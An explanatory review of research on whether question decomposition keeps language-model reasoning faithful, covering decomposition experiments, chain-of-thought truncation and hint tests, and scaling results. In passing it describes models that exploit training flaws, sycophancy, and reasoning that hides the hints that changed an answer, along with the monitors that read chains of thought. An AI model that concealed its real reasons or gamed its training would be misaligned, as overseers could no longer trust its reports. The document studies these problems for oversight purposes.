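# Does question decomposition become more or less useful for faithful reasoning as language models improve?

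## What are faithful reasoning and question decomposition, and what is disputed?

In question decomposition, a large language model splits a hard question into easier subquestions, answers each one, and uses those answers to answer the original question. Safety researchers took an interest in the technique because the written subquestions and answers may be a more accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion than the free-form reasoning that models normally write. It is an open question whether this benefit grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

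Suppose someone asks a model whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model can give a direct answer, which is just yes or no. Or it can first write a chain of thought (CoT), which is step-by-step text in the same context as the answer. The context is the text available to the model as it writes. For this question, the model might write that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore formed in 2004, which is later, so the answer is yes.

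### Why an overseer would read the reasoning

The longer reply is more useful for deciding whether to trust the answer because, unlike a bare "yes", it includes details that a reader can look up, such as a date. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that checking the process behind an output is often easier than checking the output itself, and that models are being used for more tasks whose outputs are hard to check.

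A model's chain of thought could also reveal misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend work on automated monitors that read the chain of thought and flag signs of an intent to misbehave, so that the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. They note that when models exploit flaws in their training, they often write in plain English that they are doing so ("Let's hack"). They consider the chain of thought worth having as one layer of safety among several, but do not claim that it is a full record of what the model computes.

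None of this works if the text has little to do with how the model got its answer. An overseer needs the text to be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition, that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the program's actual grounds. If the explanation is convincing but false, it may be the worst thing the judge could have.

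They therefore argue that people should not score faithfulness by reading an explanation and judging how good it looks, since that only measures plausibility. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation compresses what it explains, so anyone who looks hard enough for a mismatch will always find one. It is more useful to know how faithful a given model's explanations are on a given kind of task.

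### Ignored reasoning and biased reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues distinguish two ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful.

Reliance is how much the final answer depends on the written steps, and in ignored reasoning there is almost none. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about indie rock might settle on "yes" as soon as it has read the question, write out the dates anyway, and still say "yes" if the dates were reversed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this post-hoc reasoning, meaning text that the model writes after its answer is settled and that does not change the answer. They note that a post-hoc chain might still be faithful, if the model did compare the dates internally and then reported the comparison, and that a chain that does change the answer can still mislead. They claim only that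 reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful when it is not post-hoc.

In biased reasoning, something in the prompt changes the answer, but the chain never mentions it. Suppose the user adds, "I think the answer is no." The model now writes that The Shins formed in 2006 and concludes "no", without mentioning the user's remark. Every step supports the conclusion, and the answer may well depend on the steps, but a reader cannot tell why the date changed. The reasoning lacks disclosure, the property of mentioning influences that changed the answer.

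A model can have either property without the other, which is easier to see in the notation of Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the chain, P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut, P → A. They require a faithful chain to have three properties:

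- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who has read the chain has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. For someone who has read the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C. Changing the chain changes the answer.

Necessity is the same as reliance. Completeness is the closest of the three to disclosure, but only loosely matches it. By definition, I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), so a chain that leaves no doubt about the answer is automatically complete. The chain with the false founding date would therefore count as sufficient and complete, and perhaps necessary, even though it doesn't mention the user.

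Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that in cases like this one, a chain that omits a hint may just be incomplete. Turning a model's computation into a few sentences means leaving things out, and the hint can still affect the answer through the chain. The omission therefore doesn't show that the model ignored its own reasoning. That seems right about whether the model relies on its chain, but an overseer reading the chain still can't tell that the user's remark influenced the answer.

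### Four tests

Nobody can yet observe a model's true reasoning directly and compare it with the reasoning it writes. Researchers instead change something and observe the effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues stress that each of their tests can at best rule out one kind of failure, and that passing a test does not prove the reasoning is faithful.

In a truncation test, the researcher cuts the chain off after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, and has the model answer from what remains each time. The researcher then records how often that answer matches the one given after the full chain. If the model answers "yes" from the question alone and at every later cut, the steps were probably post-hoc. Lanham and colleagues summarise the resulting curve by the area above it, where a larger area means more reliance on the chain. The raw match rate needs careful interpretation on yes/no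 questions, because random guessing would match half the time.

In the test that inserts a mistake, a language model rewrites one step so that it is wrong, and the model under test writes the rest of the chain from that point and answers. If the mistake changes 1996 to 2006, a model that relies on its chain should switch to "no". If it changes 1996 to 1998, the answer should stay the same, so an unchanged answer does not always mean that the model ignored its reasoning. The model can also recover partway through the chain. In one chain that Radhakrishnan and colleagues print, the corrupted step is that the sight of a full moon turns people into werewolves, but two steps later the model concludes that nothing special happens. The test cannot show whether the model ignored the bad step or corrected it without writing that down.

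The test that needs the least computation compares a model's answer after a chain of thought with its direct answer to the same question. This is equivalent to truncating the entire chain. Lanham and colleagues used it in place of the fuller tests when they compared models of different sizes. If a question has one right answer and the model gets it right both ways, the two answers will match whether or not the model used the chain. This weakness matters for any comparison of weak models with strong ones.

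Biased reasoning requires a separate test, in which the experimenter adds a misleading hint toward a wrong answer to the prompt. For instance, the prompt may present that answer as the opinion of the user or of a Stanford professor. Subtler versions put the hint in the prompt's metadata or arrange the worked examples so that the correct option is always (A).

Researchers score the result in two ways. In the version that Zaman and Srivastava describe, the experimenter measures disclosure by keeping only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and counting how many of those chains mention the hint. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls when the hint is present, after checking samples of the reasoning to confirm that the model does not mention it. Their figure is closer to a measure of susceptibility, because a method scores well if hints rarely sway the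 model, even if the model would never disclose the hints that did.

Researchers have used both tests on the chain and tests with hints ever since. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of faithfulness across languages, still lists both and describes how to measure faithfulness as an unsettled question.

### One question in three formats

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of having a model write out its reasoning. In ordinary chain of thought, the model writes all its steps in one context, as in the example at the beginning of this section, which includes the dates, the comparison and the conclusion.

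CoT decomposition keeps everything in a single context but has the model write a subquestion and answer it before going on to the next. For example, the model asks when The Shins formed and answers 1996, then asks when Paramore formed and answers 2004. It then writes a marker to show that it has finished, and a closing prompt asks for the most likely answer. Throughout, the model can see the original question and anything else in the prompt, such as the user's opinion.

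Factored decomposition splits up the context as well, and proceeds in stages:

1. Decomposing. The model reads the original question and lists subquestions, each of which has to make sense to someone who has never seen the original.
2. Answering. Each subquestion goes to the model in a fresh context that shows neither the original question nor the other subquestions. One context contains the question about The Shins and another the question about Paramore. The answer to one subquestion is a subanswer.
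3. Recomposing. The model sees the original question again, this time with the collected subquestions and subanswers, and chooses its final answer from them.

The subquestions in the Shins example can be answered separately because neither date depends on the other. When one subquestion needs the answer to another, the model alternates between decomposing and answering. In one worked example from the 2023 prompts, the question is the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The model starts with a list of subquestions. The second, about who the player's wife is, has a blank for his name, which the model fills in once the first subquestion has been answered.

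That isolation is the main reason to expect more faithful reasoning from the factored format. If the user has said "I think the answer is no", the model does not see the remark when it recalls when The Shins formed, unless it copied the remark into the subquestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also expected the model to ignore less of its reasoning, because the subanswers often have a clearly specified relationship to later subquestions and to the final answer. However, the model still sees the whole prompt when it decomposes the question and when it recomposes the answer, and in recomposing it could ignore subanswers that do not fit the user's view. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to be limited. A warning that Jacovi and Goldberg gave three years earlier also applies here. They argued that the claim that a method is interpretable by design needs testing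 like any other claim.

The idea behind question decomposition is older than its use for faithful reasoning. In 2018 Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research non-profit, set out the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that hard cognitive tasks can be split into small, mostly independent ones. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates it with a person who has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom can delegate in turn. It is an open question what such an arrangement could not accomplish.

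### The dispute

Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to, and they expect the need to cover fewer tasks as models become able to do more complex reasoning internally. This could make decomposition either more or less useful. If a model could have answered without its chain of thought, the chain is weaker evidence of how it did answer, so an overseer has more reason to want a format that forces some of the work into visible subanswers. But users of such a model have less reason to accept decomposition's lower accuracy compared with the best ordinary method on the same questions and model. The model may also be more able to answer directly at the recomposition stage, regardless of the subanswers. Both could happen, since overseers might need decomposition more while developers use it less. Radhakrishnan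 and colleagues found that decomposition made reasoning more faithful but answers less accurate on the single model they tested, and wrote that they were uncertain how further training would affect the trade-off. No study appears to have measured both effects together across model sizes, so for now any answer has to combine that one direct comparison with inference from work on how models of different sizes use ordinary chains of thought.

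## What did decomposition gain and cost when both were measured?

In their July 2023 comparison, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported both the accuracy and the faithfulness of each format on the same model. No later study appears to have done this for factored decomposition. The model shared a base with Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, and Anthropic had fine-tuned it for helpfulness with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to write replies that people prefer. It is long out of date, as Claude models had reached version 4.6 by early 2026. The 2023 results therefore give only one early point on any trend.

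### The set-up

The researchers drew 300 random questions from each of four sets, 1,200 in all, and put every question in multiple-choice form:

- HotpotQA has questions that need more than one fact, such as whether two bands have the same number of members. They kept only the yes/no questions.
- StrategyQA also has yes/no questions, and the reader has to work out the necessary steps from the question itself.
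- OpenBookQA covers elementary science.
- TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

HotpotQA and StrategyQA suit decomposition, and the researchers added the other two to see how it does on less suitable questions.

The researchers compared the three written formats with two kinds of direct answer. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question, while the few-shot prompt began with 14 example questions and their answers. Few-shot is the fairer baseline because the written formats used the same 14 examples with the reasoning filled in. The researchers also sampled five outputs at a time and kept the one scored highest by a preference model, a second model trained to predict which replies people like.

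Radhakrishnan and colleagues put more work into the factored prompt than a casual user would. They chose the example questions for that format first, starting with a few simple hand-written ones and expanding the set to 14 as they fixed problems they noticed in the output, such as subquestions that nobody could answer in isolation. A prompt written with less care might have reduced accuracy more. But nobody had trained the model to decompose questions, and they thought such training might produce a method that is both more faithful and more accurate.

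### Accuracy

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question set | Zero-shot | Few-shot | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 72.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

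On average, factored decomposition lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and CoT decomposition lowered it by 0.4 points. Writing out the reasoning had raised accuracy by 6.3 points over few-shot prompting, from 79.7 to 86.0. Factored decomposition kept only 2.1 points of that gain, or a third.

Even that third is uncertain. With 1,200 questions, each average has a standard error of about one point. If the results for different formats were independent, the 4.2-point cost would be nearly three standard errors from zero, so it is probably real for this model and these questions. The 2.1-point gain over few-shot would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and factored decomposition may have done no better than answering directly after some examples. (A comparison question by question would be more precise.)

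The results also varied by question set, which the averages don't show. Factored decomposition kept 6.0 points of CoT's 10.3-point gain over few-shot on HotpotQA and 4.0 of 8.0 on StrategyQA, but only 0.6 of 4.0 on TruthfulQA. On OpenBookQA it did 2.3 points worse than few-shot. The model could already answer 88% of the OpenBookQA questions directly, so written reasoning could add little, and splitting up the questions seems only to have hurt.

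The OpenBookQA result is only weak evidence that decomposition will be less useful for stronger models, which can answer more questions directly. The loss from decomposition ranges only from 3.4 to 5.3 points across the four sets, and each set's figure has a standard error of about two points.

### Truncated and corrupted reasoning

The researchers ran two tests of reliance and two tests with misleading hints. Factored decomposition had the best score on all four.

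| Test | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when every example has the answer A (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The truncation score is roughly the percentage of answers that change when the researchers cut the reasoning short, averaged over all possible cutoff points. Factored decomposition scores nearly twice as high as CoT, but about four out of five of its truncated versions still led to the same answer. Some of those matches are luck, since two of the four question sets have only two answer options.

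For the mistake test, they had the model corrupt three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning, one at a time.

A different part of the method helps most on each test. Putting the reasoning into subquestions without separating the contexts triples the effect of a mistake (from 9.6% to 28.7%) but barely changes the truncation score. Separating the contexts nearly doubles the truncation score but adds only about five points on the mistake test. If the question-and-answer format made the model use its reasoning more, both scores should have gone up.

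One possible explanation is that the mistakes were more damaging in the decomposition formats. For CoT, the model was told to change a given step significantly, but some steps hardly matter to the answer. In one of the example chains, about whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, the first step is that he was a famous American singer and dancer. In the decomposition formats, the mistake always went into a subanswer, and in the factored format the model was told to answer the subquestion incorrectly even if it could answer it correctly. A wrong subanswer seems more likely to change the conclusion than a wrong piece of background. So some of the gap between 9.6% and 28.7% may come from the test and not from the model's reliance on its reasoning.

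Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the corrupted samples and judged that over two-thirds contained an error that should almost certainly change the answer. They conclude that the scores probably understate the model's sensitivity. If the two-thirds figure holds for each format, the model changed its answer after at most about half of the serious mistakes in factored decomposition, and after about one in seven in CoT. That is a large improvement, but in many cases an overseer could still read a false subanswer, see that it should change the final answer, and wrongly conclude that it did.

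The formats also differ in their instructions, which makes it harder to attribute the higher reliance to the separate contexts. The recomposition prompt tells the model that someone has carefully selected the subanswers for correctness and that it "should defer to them on all matters". The prompts for CoT and CoT decomposition just ask for the most likely answer given the text above. The experiment has no version of factored decomposition without the order to defer, so the higher reliance could come from the separation, the order, or both. This matters for predicting what newer models would do, because a model that does not accept the claim about careful selection might defer less.

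A high reliance score can also come from a decomposition that explains very little. One of the questions is whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. The model's first subquestions are which pests affect eggplants and whether spiders eat them, but its last is whether spiders can help control those pests and benefit eggplant farmers, which is nearly the original question. In one of the 14 examples in the prompt, the only subquestion repeats the original question, "Was Michael Jackson born in the United States?", word for word.

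If a subanswer already contains the final answer, corrupting it will usually change the final answer, so the test will show strong reliance on the subanswer. But the reader learns little more than they would from a direct answer, because they can't see how the model reached the subanswer.

### Misleading hints

In the first hint test, the user says they think a particular wrong option is correct but are curious to hear what the model thinks. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for few-shot direct answers, 21.3 points for CoT and 29.1 points for CoT decomposition. So writing subquestions in the same context as the hint made the model more susceptible to it than ordinary reasoning or no reasoning did. With factored decomposition, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, less than half as much as with CoT.

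Subtracting these falls from the accuracies on neutral prompts leaves about 65% for CoT, 57% for CoT decomposition and 73% for factored decomposition. Factored decomposition, the least accurate of the three written formats on neutral prompts, becomes the most accurate, about eight points above CoT. The 4.2-point loss in accuracy therefore applies to neutral prompts and might disappear when prompts are misleading. This test favours factored decomposition, however, because the user's suggestion is always wrong. Real users are often right, and a method that is less influenced by their suggestions then benefits less from them.

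The three formats that write out reasoning differed little in the test where every example has the answer (A). The researchers counted only the questions where (A) was wrong. On these, CoT lost 1.2 points, CoT decomposition lost 2.8, and factored decomposition gained 2.1, a gain the researchers attributed to noise. Few-shot direct answers lost 7.1 points. Writing out reasoning may have protected the model from this pattern, but there is no sign that the kind of reasoning mattered.

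They also ran an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but decided not to count it. Users introduce themselves as holding a view on philosophy, politics or research on language processing, then ask a related question. A model with no sycophancy should disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of answers with factored decomposition, 5.2% with CoT decomposition and 4.7% with CoT.

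Radhakrishnan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this result is another success for factored decomposition. The model openly discussed the user's views in its reasoning, so the bias was not hidden. They also suspect that factored decomposition did better only because the model failed to write subquestions from which it could infer those views.

The same explanation partly applies to the test with the suggested answer. In that test, the method is supposed to drop the user's remark, which has no bearing on the truth. But a subquestion can lose relevant context just as easily, which is probably one reason factored decomposition lowers accuracy. The benefit and the loss of accuracy may therefore partly have the same cause.

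### The combined score

Radhakrishnan and colleagues combine the results into one faithfulness score. They average the results of the two hint tests (−11.3 for CoT, −16.0 for CoT decomposition, −3.6 for factored decomposition), rescale that average and the two reliance scores to between 0 and 1, and take the mean of the three. They plot this score against accuracy and conclude that CoT decomposition falls between the other two formats in faithfulness.

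Factored decomposition comes first however one weights the tests, because it has the best score on each. The rank of CoT decomposition is much less secure. Suppose that for each measure the worst of the three formats gets 0 and the best gets 1:

| Measure | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
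| Hints (both tests) | 0.38 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

CoT decomposition beats CoT only because of the mistake test. Without that test, CoT would lead, 0.19 to 0.05. The three measures are weighted equally, so reliance gets two-thirds of the weight and hints get one-third. CoT would also lead if hints got more than about 54%.

The researchers acknowledge that CoT decomposition looks less faithful than CoT on the hint tests, and say they average the measures because they make no claim about which is more important. But an overseer who mostly worries about a model hiding why it favoured an answer should care more about the hint tests, where CoT decomposition does worse. The mistakes may also have been more damaging in the decomposition formats, so the case for CoT decomposition as a compromise seems weak. It loses almost no accuracy, but its only clear gain is on the test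 that is hardest to compare across formats.

### Bad subquestions

Most of the decompositions were sensible. They often began with a general question about the topic, followed by a question about each option to rule out the wrong ones, as in the examples shown to the model.

In the factored format, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. Its instructions for answering subquestions are to reply "Unknown" when it lacks the necessary context, as with "What is the dog's name?" When a subquestion went unanswered, the model sometimes repeated it without adding the missing information, and failed again.

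Occasionally the subanswers supported more than one option, and the model might choose the right one without explaining why. The researchers would have liked it to discuss which of the supported options was correct.

One of the TruthfulQA samples shows how this can happen. The question is when you should watch out for vampires, and the options are at night, in dark places, during the full moon, or not at all because they aren't real. In separate contexts, the model answers that according to folklore vampires do not exist, that they are active at night, and that the phase of the moon affects them. It then generates a subquestion about when you should watch out for them given all this, and answers "During a new moon", which isn't one of the options. In recomposition, it chooses dark places.

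Readers can see every subanswer, but none mentions dark places, so they can't tell whether the model reasoned that a new moon makes for a dark night or picked the option that sounded closest. One subquestion also goes wrong. The model asks whether vampires exist according to folklore, but the answer it gets would make sense only if the question hadn't mentioned folklore.

In some of the prompt's examples of answering subquestions, the model reasons step by step and then gives a short result. Recomposition receives only the result. An overseer could read the reasoning, but it is an ordinary chain of thought, which the model might have ignored even if the subanswer is good. The original problem therefore remains on a smaller scale. The truncation and mistake tests don't check for this, because they change the subanswers rather than the reasoning behind them.

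### What one model and four question sets leave open

These results come from one model, so they can't show how the gain in faithfulness or the loss in accuracy changes with capability. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that models without RLHF may ignore their reasoning more or less often than the model they tested, which could increase or reduce the benefit of decomposition. When they announced the results, they also said they had very low confidence that the 4.2-point loss in accuracy would generalise widely.

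The question sets are also narrow. All four consist of short questions with a list of possible answers, which makes decomposition easier because the model can write one subquestion for each option. It couldn't do that when writing a proof or a program. Long tasks of that kind may need far more steps, and each step may be harder to write so that it makes sense alone. They are also the tasks where an overseer would most want faithful reasoning. The study did not test whether people or monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read the subanswers, which the researchers list as future work.

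### The nearest later tests

There appears to be no direct replication, either on a newer model or across several model sizes. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models of different sizes on separately answered subquestions, but it measured accuracy and consistency, not faithfulness.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both the benefits and drawbacks of decomposition. It studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and puts them in the model's prompt. The paper's method has the model state the answer that the document implies, state the answer it would give from its own knowledge, compare the two, find the premise on which they conflict, and resolve the conflict. The steps are fixed and all happen in one context, so the method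 resembles CoT decomposition more than the factored format.

On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1% when the documents contained planted errors, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% when the documents were unaltered. That drop is far larger than the one in 2023, though the task was different and the prompt told the model to look for conflicts. The pattern is similar to the one with suggested answers, where decomposition lowered accuracy on neutral prompts but kept it higher on misleading ones.

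Chen and colleagues then inserted a false statement into the model's reasoning, that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the document completely. Gemini's accuracy with decomposition fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative drop of 64.1%, compared with a relative drop of 4.1% with CoT. This agrees with the 2023 finding that models rely more on decomposed reasoning.

That result did not hold on three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6). With decomposition, the same insertion changed accuracy by between a 7% fall and a 3% rise. On Sonnet, CoT was more sensitive than decomposition, with a relative fall of 20.3%. Decomposition still made all three models 2 to 5 points more accurate on the documents with planted errors, so they benefited somewhat from the format without showing much dependence on what they had written.

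This is some evidence that the gain in reliance found in 2023 depends on the model, but a cleaner test is needed. The inserted sentence combines a false claim with a promise to trust the document, so the fall on Gemini may partly reflect how readily it follows instructions. The Claude models may have noticed the false claim and corrected it without saying so, which would look the same as ignoring it. The researchers ran each test once and did not check whether the differences between methods were statistically significant. They also compared models from two companies, which is weak evidence of what happens as one kind of model becomes more capable.

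## Do larger models ignore their written reasoning more often?

The claim that larger models ignore more of what they write comes from a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues compared models of the same kind, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). On most tasks, the largest model's answers depended less on its chain of thought than those of a model with 13 billion parameters. The forum post that announced the paper, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, called this inverse scaling, meaning that a measured property gets worse as models get larger. Another forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, notes that the literature often cites the paper.

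If larger models do ignore their written reasoning more often, ordinary reasoning is becoming less useful to overseers and there is more for decomposition to fix. But some of the trend would appear even if larger models used their reasoning as much as smaller ones do, because larger models get more questions right.

### The comparison across sizes

Lanham and colleagues expected larger models to ignore their written reasoning more often. They reasoned that a model that can already predict the answer confidently has little need for a chain of thought, while a smaller model may benefit more from one and so rely on it more.

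They used models fine-tuned with RLHF and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA also appear in the decomposition experiment. The other six were:

- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which contain grade-school science questions at two levels of difficulty.
- AQuA, which contains algebra word problems.
- LogiQA, which contains logic questions from China's civil service exam.
- MMLU, which contains exam questions on 57 subjects.
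- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best continuation of a text. The questions are trivial for people but were hard for language models at the time.

The researchers measured the same-answer rate, which is how often a model's direct answer matches its answer after a chain of thought. They used this as a shortcut for the full truncation and mistake tests, arguing that it predicts those tests' results well and, for example, ranks the question sets in the same order. However, the scores they report for the fuller tests come from a 175B model, so this is good evidence that the shortcut works across tasks, but not that it works across model sizes.

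On seven of the eight sets, the 13B model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175B model did. On most sets, the frequency of changed answers fell steadily as model size increased from 13B to 175B.

Below 13B the trend went the other way. On six of the sets, the 13B model changed its answer more often than any other model. The two exceptions, AQuA and LogiQA, were also the hardest sets for the 175B model. The researchers suspect that the smaller models could not yet use a chain of thought, since it gave them little or no gain in accuracy. They conclude that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

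### Addition problems

Lanham and colleagues varied the difficulty directly by having the models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. The models wrote the sum instead of choosing from a list, so they were unlikely to give the same answer twice by luck. The two smallest models did not reliably return a whole number, so the researchers left them out.

The same-answer rate rose with model size on every kind of problem and, for a given model size, was higher on easier problems. This is consistent with the models using the steps when they needed them. A large model may get 264 + 964 right without written steps, but the steps can help more when it has to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. In the paper's sample, the 175B model adds these in pairs (181, 140, 79 and 92) and correctly gets 492.

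The researchers conclude that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks.

### How accuracy limits the measure

The same-answer rate has a built-in limit. Suppose a model gets a fraction p of the questions right by direct answer and a fraction q right with a chain of thought. Each question has only one right answer, so whenever the two answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. The direct answer is wrong on 1 − p of the questions and the other answer is wrong on 1 − q, which gives

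share of answers that differ ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − q).

The 175B model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right both with and without a chain of thought. Its two answers to a question could differ only if at least one was wrong, so they could differ on at most 4% + 4% = 8% of the questions. On AQuA, it got 28% right without a chain and 43% with one. Those error rates add up to 72% + 57% = 129%, so they don't limit how often the answers could differ.

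The next table gives this ceiling and Lanham and colleagues' truncation score for all eight sets. The truncation scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more reliance.

| Question set | Direct accuracy (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) | Most answers that could differ (%) | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | no limit | 44 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | no limit | 26 |
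| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 78 | 11 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 63 | 12 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 61 | 12 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 34 | 7 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 22 | 5 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 8 | 2 |

The sets fall in almost the same order in the two right-hand columns, so a model's high accuracy can look like unfaithfulness. The ceiling strictly applies only to removing the whole chain, but a similar one holds wherever the researchers cut it.

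The ceiling set by accuracy doesn't explain the scores of 11 or 12 on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU, which are far below it. The 175B model probably did settle many of those answers before writing its reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning had a large effect on the answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

The same limit applies to the tests of decomposition. A less accurate method has more room to change its answers, which gave factored decomposition a slight advantage on the truncation test in 2023. If removing all the reasoning leaves a model about as accurate as few-shot prompting did (79.7%), at most about 34% of answers can change for CoT and 38% for factored decomposition. That difference is too small to explain the gain in reliance on the reasoning, because the truncation score nearly doubled, from 10.8 for CoT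 to 20.5 for factored decomposition.

The benefit of decomposition would be harder to detect on a stronger model. If a current model got 96% of the same questions right in every format, with or without its reasoning, removing the reasoning could change at most 8% of its answers. The measured benefit would then shrink even if the model relied on its subanswers as much as weaker models do.

### Three other model families

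Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the scaling experiment on models that anyone can download. They could not use Anthropic's models because the company offered only one size at a time. They tested three families:

- Llama 2, Meta's chat models with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters.
- FLAN-T5, with 77M to 11.3B parameters, and the related 20B model FLAN-UL2.
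- Pythia DPO, with 70M to 2.8B parameters.

The researchers suspected that the small models' high same-answer rates had nothing to do with reasoning. A weak model may prefer a certain letter regardless of the question, and so give the same answer with or without a chain of thought. The smallest Pythia model appears to have done this. On ARC Easy, its two answers matched on every question, but it got only 22.8% of them right, about the same as guessing. It also scored 100% when answering directly on TruthfulQA, where the original data always lists the correct option first. Its score fell to 26% when the researchers shuffled the options.

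To correct for this, they measured how often a model picks the same letter by direct answer before and after the options are shuffled. Call this rate N. The corrected score is

normalised unfaithfulness = same-answer rate / N.

On the raw measure, the Pythia models had the same V-shaped pattern as Anthropic's, with answers changing most often at a middle size. After normalisation, the V became much shallower. The apparent unfaithfulness of the smallest models therefore came mostly from their tendency to choose certain letters.

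Weak models can also look more faithful than they are. With the answer options in their original order, the 1B Pythia model changed 93% of its AQuA answers after a chain of thought, which would make its reasoning extremely faithful by this measure. But its accuracy was 20.5% without the chain and 18.5% with it, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. When the researchers shuffled the options, the model changed only 58% of its answers. Because the result depends so much on the order of the options, the measure isn't very informative about models that can't do the task.

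Llama 2 is the most useful family for studying inverse scaling because all three of its models beat guessing on most of the sets. Bentham and colleagues found that the family's same-answer rate rose with model size, both before and after normalisation. They take this as support for Lanham and colleagues' conclusion about capability.

However, reliance started to fall at 13B for Anthropic's models, about 1B for Pythia and apparently below 7B for Llama 2. On addition, the 13B Llama model changed its answers most often for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, although the easier two-digit problems should have favoured a smaller model. With only three sizes to compare, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

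The FLAN-T5 results add little because they show no clear trend and some of the published figures look wrong. On ARC Easy, the 77M, 2.85B and 11.3B models match to two decimal places on both accuracies and on the same-answer rate.

### The link with accuracy

Bentham and colleagues also found that accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the raw same-answer rate (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the normalised score (R² = 0.740). They conclude that the measure is too crude and reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful.

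Some of this correlation comes from the normalisation itself. Consider three models answering questions with four options:

| Model | Same-answer rate | N | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The third model follows the correct option to its new position, which has the same letter as before only a quarter of the time, so N is small and the normalised score is large. The score therefore rises from 1 to 4 as a model goes from knowing nothing to knowing everything, regardless of how it uses its chain of thought. So it isn't very surprising that the trend in Llama 2 remained after normalisation.

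Comparing the raw figures for Llama 2 with the ceiling is more informative. Bentham and colleagues publish enough to calculate the ceiling for each model: both accuracies and the same-answer rate. The figures below are percentages for the 7B and 70B models, from tests where the options were shuffled once and kept in that order for both answers.

| Question set | Direct accuracy | Answers changed by CoT | Most that could change |
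|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 76 → 93 | 24 → 9 | 52 → 16 |
| ARC Challenge | 57 → 78 | 35 → 23 | 87 → 47 |
| OpenBookQA | 58 → 80 | 39 → 26 | 86 → 47 |
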